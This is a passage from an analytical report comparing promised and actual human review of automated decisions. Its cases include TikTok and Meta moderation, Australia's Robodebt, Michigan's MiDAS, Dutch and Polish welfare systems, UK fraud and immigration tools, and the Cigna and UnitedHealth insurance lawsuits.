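
| Misinformation videos worldwide | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone watched them | 80.1% | 93% |

These figures support TikTok's claim that its moderation had become faster. They cover only the videos TikTok removed, so they cannot show how many it missed or how many it removed by mistake, which are errors a trained moderator who understands nuance might prevent. The later quarter also ended just as TikTok finished the cuts, too early to show their effect. Law said TikTok had tested the changes beforehand and shared some of the results with Ofcom, the British regulator. The committee had complained in November that TikTok showed it no data.

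It is also uncertain how much human review TikTok lost. TBIJ (2024), an investigative news organisation, reported that during an earlier round of British cuts, the company told staff it would work more closely with outside contractors. One of these contractors had paid some moderators in Colombia as little as £235 a month in 2022, when British moderators earned about £2,000. TikTok may therefore have replaced some of the London reviewers with cheaper ones elsewhere. Neither of Law's April letters gave the number of moderators. After the cuts became public, a TikTok executive told LBC that the company would have "many thousands" of safety professionals. This could be the same workforce as the "tens of thousands", although the phrase suggests a smaller number.

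The London cuts and the earlier praise for human moderators are well documented, but a fall in TikTok's worldwide review capacity is not. Users could not have told from the company's statements whether a moderator would have more or less time to review their video.

### Meta's product reviews

Before Meta launched a new feature, staff checked whether it might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. These reviews covered products rather than decisions about individuals, but they are relevant here because Meta repeatedly assured the public that people did them, and that assurance remained in place after people's share of the work changed.

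At first the reviewers had some power. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) described how the company's privacy review had delayed a grant programme for small European businesses until the right safeguards were in place. According to Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024), the process covered an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month. Swipe Insight's *Meta Reports $8 Billion Investment in Privacy Infrastructure Since 2019*, a digest of the company's next report, put the figure at 1,400 a year later. Unless Meta added reviewers or made them faster, each review would have had about 14 per cent less time. The digest also mentions more than 3,000 employees who worked mainly on privacy, but it does not say how many of them reviewed products, so the time spent on each review is unknown.

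In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that, according to internal documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach Facebook or Instagram users. Under the new process, a product team filled in a questionnaire and in most cases received an "instant decision" from an AI system, which listed the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirmed that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but only if the product team decided that they should.

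Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used "human expertise" for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audited the automated decisions. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that technology added "consistency and predictability" to the low-risk decisions.

This defence is plausible but incomplete. Many product updates are probably minor, and a reviewer who no longer has to approve them has more time for the rest. If Meta automated 90 per cent of 1,400 reviews a month, people would have 140 left to examine. However, the internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people and the safety of its AI products. The company also left much of the decision about what counted as novel or complex to product teams, which Allyn and Bond report it judged partly on how quickly they launched products.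 Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company did not evaluate them mainly on privacy.

Meta had narrowed its promise of human review from nearly every product to novel and complex ones. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, had told employees about "empowering product teams" on an internal network in March 2025. Meta gave the narrower public wording in reply to journalists who had obtained the documents.

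Meta also had a legal reason to keep some kind of review process. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required privacy reviews. In Europe, stricter rules for online platforms may have slowed the change. According to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the European Union. Based on the documents, European users might be somewhat insulated from the new process, so the same promise of human expertise could have meant more in Europe than in the United States.

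In October 2025 Meta cut jobs on its risk team. Protti told staff that the company was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process, which Protti said had delivered "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Protti did not say how many jobs would go. According to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), insiders told the New York Times that the cuts affected more than 100 employees, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported Protti's explanation that technology could now handle routine work.

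Five months later, in the public post *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI was now part of the core of the programme. It filled in documents, identified legal requirements and caught possible problems early, which Protti said strengthened "expert decision-making". Digital Watch wrote in its summary of the post, *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*, that human experts "remain central" to the process. Meta had by then been open about the automation, and experts with better tools may well make better decisions. But Meta cut jobs between referring to "human expertise" in May 2025 and "expert decision-making" in March 2026, and a reader who compared the two phrases would not have guessed that it had dismissed any experts.

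The evidence on Meta's content moderation is thinner. Yiu told MPs in February 2025 that 40,000 people at Meta worked on trust and safety. That May the company wrote that using AI to screen harmless posts "frees up capacity for our reviewers", who could then concentrate on posts more likely to break the rules. By June 2026 Meta was replacing 50 per cent of human reviews with AI, according to one headline in the OECD's collection of news coverage, *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). If Meta halved human reviews but kept all its reviewers, they would have twice as much time for each remaining case, whereas if it also dismissed half of them, the time per case would stay the same. Without a later staffing figure to compare with the 40,000, the public cannot tell whether Meta used the freed capacity for harder cases or cut it.

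## Promised and actual review in welfare and immigration decisions

Outsiders could only estimate how much human review TikTok and Meta had lost, because the companies held the figures. Government agencies answer to courts, auditors and public inquiries that can demand documents and question officials, so the evidence about them is sometimes much better. The best evidence comes from Australia and Michigan, where agencies took staff out of benefit decisions without having clearly promised that a person would check each one. In Poland, the Netherlands and Britain, officials were supposed to check or decide the cases themselves, and the dispute is about how much their involvement was worth.

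### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to reclaim benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The department had used these records to find discrepancies for years, but staff used to investigate before it demanded money. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes the older process. The department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year but investigated only roughly 20,000 of the riskiest, because investigating the rest by hand cost too much.

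A compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact dates and payments. In 2009–10, these checks confirmed that the recipient had been paid correctly in 25.5 per cent of discrepancies, according to *Data matching*, a chapter from an Australian Senate inquiry.

Under the new system, which the department fully launched in September 2016, software sent a letter asking the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt.

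This method, called income averaging, could produce a debt that the person did not owe. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and spent the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. If the employer's record listed the whole year as the period of employment, the software would divide $13,000 by 26 and attribute $500 of income to every fortnight, including those on benefits. An officer could have found the error with one call to the employer. The average was also the wrong figure to use because the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

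A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. It found that the department wanted to reduce, and "preferably obviate", human involvement on its side because the expected savings depended on doing so (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The department planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as its officers used to handle in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

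The government claimed that little had changed, though it did not tell these people that an officer had checked their debts. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. When complaints filled the news in January 2017, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, said the only major change was that the system was "more automated so we can complete more checks" (The New Daily, *Centrelink debt system a ‘success’*, 2017). Someone who remembered the old process could reasonably have thought that officers were still investigating.

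Tudge also said that people could call an officer for help at any point. But the department had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters to push people online, and it told compliance officers to direct callers online too. People who rang the general lines faced long waits, and Glenn found that the staff who answered did not always know how the system worked. The department later added the number to its letters, but an officer's help with uploading payslips still did not replace an investigation before the department demanded money.

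Tudge defended the system by pointing out that only 1.6 per cent of people who received a debt notice had asked for a formal review, about the same share as before. This was weak evidence that the debts were right, because people cannot easily challenge a debt they have not heard of or do not understand. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

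Losing the officers was only part of the problem, because staff who applied the new approach by hand followed instructions that led to the same mistakes. They handled about 100,000 discrepancies this way from July 2015, before the online system was ready. They too could raise a debt from the tax data when a recipient did not respond. The older checks had protected recipients because officers had to look for evidence of what each recipient had earned.

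### How Robodebt survived scrutiny

The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 could have exposed all this. Glenn recognised that the department no longer sought information from employers and criticised its letters, planning and customer service, but concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time of the decision. This qualification was serious because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown many debts to be wrong. Ministers still used the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful and appropriate.

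Officials had also misled the Ombudsman. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials at first gave the Ombudsman only a newer opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed them, they handed over the earlier advice and falsely claimed that the proposal had changed since.

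In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in that department, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services for misleading officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence.

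Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, did find the fault and cancelled a number of debts, because an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept using averages for everybody else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them. These reviewers had the information, skill and authority to correct a wrong decision, but they could do so only for people who managed to reach them.

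Two court cases in 2019 forced a change. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the department told employees that staff would take over the averaging system's work. Stuart Robert, then the minister for government services, said that the computer-driven method had affected only a "small cohort", according to The New Daily (2019). The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

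Australia's public service union blamed the scheme on years of budget cuts, and called it a false economy because staff had to leave other work to handle disputes. The department had removed the officers who could have prevented many of these disputes. It also had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries.

CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departmental websites, access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts, and a body to audit automated decisions, but it did not recommend that an official check every automated decision. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

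### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan launched MiDAS, its computer system for unemployment insurance, in October 2013. Lawsuits and repeated reviews, rather than a royal commission, produced detailed evidence of what people did and did not do. According to press accounts, the Unemployment Insurance Agency cut about a third of its staff around the launch.

In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan confirmed that the system could take a case from the first flag to a fraud finding by itself. According to FindLaw's copy of a later ruling, an unreturned questionnaire led to a finding, and certain multiple-choice answers could too. Failing to respond counted against people in Michigan much as it did in Australia, but Michigan accused them of dishonesty as well as claiming a debt.

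According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the questionnaires and fraud decisions gave the name of the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, under the words "authorized by". She had ultimate responsibility for approving the forms, but nobody had to authorise a particular accusation before the software sent it. A claimant could easily have misread the line to mean that she had authorised the accusation itself.

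Employees at later stages of the process also had no power over the finding. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she could not stop a collection. Her staff told callers who disputed a decision to hang up and ring customer service, because agency policy did not allow them to transfer the call. When people accused of fraud went bankrupt, another unit prepared files for the state attorney general. Its employees did not review the documents and had no procedure for checking whether the accusation was valid. A claimant might therefore have dealt with several employees without finding anyone who could reconsider the case.

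Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy group, testified that he had recommended against the rules the software used to find fraud, but that his superiors ignored him. The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015. Moffet-Massey said she ordered this after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

The following month, a federal labour official told Moffet-Massey that an automated system "may not" make a determination of fraud. She replied that her staff had spent countless hours searching the regulations and found no such limit. The labour department formally found a violation in November. Before the shut-off, the agency had defended deciding cases by computer rather than falsely promising human review.

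The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised human review afterwards, saying in autumn 2015 that employees would begin double-checking the computer's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A legal settlement in early 2017 then committed the agency to practices it had adopted after the shut-off, according to its own *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

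### How many of Michigan's accusations were wrong

Michigan's auditor general criticised MiDAS in two audits in 2016, and the agency largely accepted the first, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But the best-known error rate comes from the agency's own re-examination of its cases. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, had asked for an inquiry (Associated Press, 2017). The agency published further results over the following months.

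| Cases | Number | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone, reviewed by the end of 2016 | 22,427 | 93 per cent |
| Flagged by computer with some staff involvement, about half of them reviewed by May 2017 | About 28,000 | 44 or 47.5 per cent |
| All cases in the completed review, August 2017 | 62,784 | Nearly 70 per cent |

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency withdrew the fraud finding in 20,965 cases, which is the exact count behind the first row. The agency had not yet reviewed all the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the total number of cases flagged for fraud at 53,633, and Levin immediately demanded that the agency review the rest.

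Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the agency's next review, which covered cases in which staff had taken some part and had contacted the claimant. In May 2017, Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had reversed about 44 per cent of those reviewed so far, while Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published the same day, put the figure at 47.5 per cent. On either figure, the agency reversed nearly half of the accusations it reviewed, even though an employee had been involved the first time.

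The two groups of cases are hard to compare because staff had been in contact with the claimants in the second group, while the computer alone decided many cases in which the claimant had never answered. The figures also do not show whether staff investigated carefully in each case or did little more than record a reply.

The final total covers 49,910 people, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). It includes every case in which the computer system played some part and the claimant had not appealed, so it is not an error rate for either the computer or the staff. Gilman writes in a law review article that MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's count of about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement.

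The agency's answer changed once the first results were public. In January 2017 the state moved Moffet-Massey to another job, and Wanda Stokes, whose department included the agency, apologised. "I really feel horrible about this whole situation," she told the Associated Press (2017). By August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

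The people who sued had less success. One federal judge wrote that by most accounts the system "lacked human oversight" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*), but the four remaining plaintiffs' claims failed on appeal (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

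### Poland's employment advisers

In Poland's system for profiling the unemployed, unlike the Australian and American ones, advisers had the final say from the start. They asked job seekers a set of questions, and the software used the answers to assign a profile.

Advisers reportedly changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. Campaigners treated this as evidence that the computer was making the decisions. The figure alone cannot prove that, but the advisers' heavy workloads and the pressure from some managers make it plausible. Settling the question would have required an independent re-examination of the profiles, like the one in Michigan.

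The 0.58 per cent figure might also understate the advisers' influence. Advisers asked the questions and entered the answers, so an adviser who disagreed with a likely result could have recorded an unclear answer differently. The software would then have produced the profile the adviser wanted, and no change would have appeared in the statistics. Neither job seekers nor auditors could have seen this influence.

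Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system in 2018 because parliament had not set out in a statute what data the offices could collect. The government abandoned profiling the following year, so the courts never properly tested the promise that advisers made the decisions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often demanding that they repay everything they had received. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to help choose which applications to check. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores.

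But Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the system gave the officials no information about why an application had received a high risk score. They could check the file for missing documents or inconsistencies, but they could not judge whether the model had flagged it for a bad reason. One risk indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and an official who knew that nationality had raised the score could at least have objected.

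A high score could also affect how officials read the file. They might see a missing signature as evidence of fraud when they would have considered it an oversight in an ordinary application. This is the danger of automation bias, although the Dutch evidence shows only what information officials lacked, not how each of them reached a decision.

More information would not have prevented the whole scandal. The law and the authority's strict interpretation of it allowed small mistakes to lead to enormous repayments. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, and rejected the parents' objections. As in Australia's manual phase, people applied harsh rules and sometimes added their own prejudices. Giving the same officials explanations of the model's outputs might have made little difference to many of these families.

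Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years uncovering the facts. A parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority had already found the tax authority's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021.

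### The British fraud models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to choose benefit claims for investigation, and says that a human always makes the final decision. The public evidence does not show that this promise is false, but the promise does not cover the earlier choice of whom to investigate, which software may make. An investigation can mean delays, demands for documents and worry, even when the official clears the claim.

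Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that one DWP algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). This alarming figure counts mistaken flags, not wrong final decisions. The department normally learns that a flag was wrong only when somebody examines the claim and finds it correct. The figure may therefore show both that reviewers did their job and how many people the software put through an unnecessary check.

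A human decision at the end also cannot correct unfairness in who gets selected. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 claimants, with 5 per cent of claims wrong in both. The software picks 200 people from the first group and 100 from the second, no better than at random within each. Perfect reviewers would find 10 wrong claims in the first group and 5 in the second, and the department could truthfully say that a human had made every final decision correctly. But the reviewers would still have investigated 190 people whose claims were correct in the first group and only 95 in the second.

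Privacy International (2025), a British campaign organisation, told the same committee that a DWP machine-learning system for checking claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, had shown troubling signs of bias. It cited the department's own fairness analysis from February 2024, which the department had released in redacted form under freedom of information law. A disability group had also taken legal action against the department, with support from the legal campaign group Foxglove. That case had ended by May 2025, when Foxglove published what the department had explained about its fraud algorithm.

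These disclosures help outsiders understand whom the software selects, but the DWP's promise concerns what officials do next. To check that promise, the public would need to know what an official sees about a flagged claim, how long the official has to review it, and whether payments stop in the meantime. It would also help to know how officials treat similar claims that were not flagged. If officials found fault more often with flagged claims than with similar unflagged ones, the flag would be influencing the final decision as well as the selection.

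### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, which runs the UK's immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should pursue and what action they might take. The department has described IPIC as a rules-based tool for organising work and said that officials consider each recommendation individually.

Documents obtained by Privacy International reportedly show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials can still disagree, but agreeing takes less work. If each explanation takes three minutes to write, an official who rejects 10 recommendations in a day spends half an hour on explanations. That time could matter if managers judge officials by the number of cases they complete.

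The Home Office could have good reasons to ask officials to explain why they reject the tool's recommendations. Explanations discourage arbitrary decisions, can help managers notice when the tool keeps making the same mistake, and may later help a migrant challenge inconsistent treatment. But accepting a recommendation without question can be just as arbitrary. Requiring a short reason for both acceptances and rejections would reduce the incentive to agree, though officials might start pasting in stock phrases. The department could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, which would take less time.

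In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the UK's data protection regulator about the government's use of algorithms and their effect on migrants. Alex Pirlot de Corbion, the organisation's director of strategy, told the parliamentary committee in October that the Home Office "has seemingly been using" algorithms in decisions about detention, deportation and electronic tagging. The organisation did not know how much influence the algorithms had, and it said that government agencies gave very little clarity about their use of such tools.

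The unequal demand for explanations is a good reason to suspect a gap between promised and actual review. However, the complaint, the committee's hearing and its general conclusions on human review in September 2026 do not establish that officials merely approve what IPIC recommends. Confirming this would require figures on how often officials reject recommendations and an independent check of those they accept.

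### Kinds of gap and who exposed them

The cases can be grouped by what the public heard. The table lists a gap as established only where an inquiry, court or review confirmed it.

| System | What the agency said about people | What they did | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Little had changed, and an officer was available by telephone | Officers no longer verified income before the department raised a debt | Recipients, welfare groups, tribunal members and litigants, then a royal commission |
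| MiDAS | No clear promise until automatic decisions ended in 2015 | Nobody checked many accusations, and staff involvement left many errors in others | Claimants, lawyers, journalists, federal officials and a member of Congress |
| Polish profiling | Advisers had the final say | They reportedly changed 0.58 per cent of profiles; how many wrong ones they accepted is unknown | Campaigners and official bodies |
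| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials examined high-risk applications | They did so without knowing the reasons for the score | Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament |
| DWP models | A human always makes the final decision | Officials review flagged claims; no gap at this stage is established | Campaigners, through litigation and information requests |
| IPIC | Officials consider each recommendation | Rejecting one reportedly takes more effort than accepting it; the effect is unknown | Privacy International, through information requests |

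Robodebt and MiDAS caused the best-documented harm, but they are weak examples of a false promise of human review. They show the harm done by removing people who could investigate. The Polish and Dutch cases are closer to nominal review, since people were present but lacked support or information. In the British cases, the promise may be literally true but leave out the part of the process that worries claimants.

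Employees were often best placed to spot problems early. In Michigan, warnings from staff led to the shut-off, although Geskey's earlier advice had changed nothing. An Australian compliance worker told the public service union that the team could have pointed out many problems if managers had consulted them before the launch. Agencies that remove staff from decisions also lose people who might have warned them about wrong decisions.

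Outsiders usually had to start with individual complaints, which show that something has gone wrong but not how often. An agency can therefore dismiss them as exceptions. Michigan could no longer dismiss them after it re-examined more than 20,000 cases. In Australia, individual tribunal decisions had little effect on the wider scheme until court cases forced the government to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion.

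Official overseers had a mixed record. Federal labour officials told Michigan that a computer could not decide that somebody had committed fraud, but by then the state's agency had been letting one do so for almost two years. Australia's Ombudsman had access to the department's staff and documents, yet still produced a report that ministers could use to defend Robodebt. The scheme ended in November 2019, nearly three years after newspapers began describing people with clearly wrong debts.

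## Promised and actual review in health insurance

American health insurers promise review by a doctor, whereas welfare agencies promised, at most, that an official would look at a case. Many states require a doctor to review refusals made on medical grounds, and some insurance plans state that a doctor will decide. Patients can therefore sue over the review itself, and courts can order an insurer to hand over its records.

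### How an insurer decides

An insurer can decide whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it, through prior authorisation, or afterwards, when the doctor sends a claim. The patient may go without treatment if the insurer refuses in advance, or get the bill if it refuses the claim.

Software can instantly check the codes for a patient's illness and treatment, but whether the patient needed the treatment is a medical question. Typically, a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it, according to a 2023 investigation of the insurer Cigna by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the insurer's policy and use medical judgement. Former executives said that processing a refusal can cost a few hundred dollars, as much as some of the disputed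 tests.

A doctor's signature makes a refusal look like a second medical opinion, which may discourage patients from appealing. The signature also matters legally because the insurer can cite it as evidence that a qualified person made the decision. Maryland, for example, requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating cases. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" a computer's output would have difficulty complying.

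Patients can appeal a denial to the insurer and often then to an independent reviewer, but few do. PBS News Hour cited federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them, so nearly all the others had no review after the first.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to find savings, developed it with his team. They drew up a list of tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses, and software checked each claim against it. If the treatment did not match the diagnosis, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director in a batch with many others. The director signed the whole batch electronically, and each patient received a letter with the director's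 name on it.

Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, enough to read about 3,000 of the 300,000 files for two minutes each. The average doesn't show how much time doctors spent on any one claim, but they cannot have properly read more than a small fraction of the claims.

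Some medical judgement went into the list. Muney said that it identified care that was unnecessary or even harmful, and that having doctors review each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle". But a list cannot take account of an individual patient's reasons for needing a test. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary".

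Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his own doctor had found the deficiency through that test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted his records and still reached the wrong answer, so more time and information would not have guaranteed a better review.

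In at least one case, PxDx replaced automatic payment rather than careful review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. Cigna estimated in a presentation that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it went ahead. In another document, it estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 890 patients would appeal, and the other refusals would stand, including any that were wrong.

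Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that describing it as a way for doctors to reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also said the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the number of refusals. Its explanation about faster payment may be partly true, since an insurer can use the same list to refuse mismatched claims and approve matching ones quickly. But for the nerve test, at least, Cigna was already paying every claim, so adding the test to the list could only produce refusals.

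### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients filed a class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that an algorithm decided whether care was medically necessary, although their plans promised that a medical director would decide. Cigna replied that, by the patients' own account, doctors used the system to deny claims, so a medical director had made the decision.

In March 2025 the judge, Dale Drozd, rejected this argument. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) holds that Cigna could not read the plan as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. Under the ruling, a promise that a doctor will decide is a promise of more than a signature. However, the judge had to assume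 at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna had broken the promise.

In the same ruling, the judge found that PxDx had not been involved in refusing claims from three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company sent a separate letter with every PxDx refusal and had sent none to these three, and the patients offered no evidence to the contrary. All six also lost their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. A patient can therefore have a valid complaint about how an insurer reviewed a claim without showing that the refusal was wrong.

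Another patient, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed his insurance claim, which by itself would not have told him whether a doctor had opened the file. He said he learned that Cigna had used the system on his claims only in 2023, from ProPublica's article. The judge considered the letter enough notice to make some of Rentsch's legal claims too late, but allowed the one about the promised medical director to continue because Rentsch may not have had actual knowledge of what Cigna was doing.

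In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims had violated ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. Cigna had earlier told the court that ProPublica's article was "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) by Simeon Morbey, for the patients, and Richard Nicholson, for Cigna. They proposed giving the patients until 29 October to apply to represent everyone in the same position. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. The internal figures and the former doctors' accounts are strong evidence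 that review was nominal, but no trial has yet tested them.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home. The software predicts how long a patient will need this care by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used it for Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the private alternative to Medicare, the government's health insurance for older and disabled people.

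UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict only guides clinicians and does not decide what a plan covers. But press reports in 2023 described managers who expected staff to keep patients' stays close to its predictions. Both accounts could be true if staff had formal authority to approve longer stays but risked trouble with their managers for doing so often, much like the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

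The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the tool to refuse care improperly. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrode several of their state-law claims. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), he let them continue only with claims that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its Evidence of Coverage, the document that describes members' coverage. As in the Cigna case, the lawsuit could continue because of the insurer's own wording.

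According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth on 9 March 2026 to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in deciding claims. These include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group*. UnitedHealth's denial and the press reports cannot settle whether the tool guided clinicians or constrained them, but these records could help.

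The case was still far from a verdict in late 2026, and the court had not yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from questioning prices approved by a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota.

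According to the insurance broker NFP, a US Senate committee report found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals of care after hospital stays at the largest insurers. The finding concerns outcomes across several companies, so it does not show how UnitedHealth's clinicians used this tool.

### Reading the 90 per cent figure

The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. This figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, about nine in ten of which were reversed. It does not show what share of all refusals were wrong, because that also depends on the refusals that nobody appealed.

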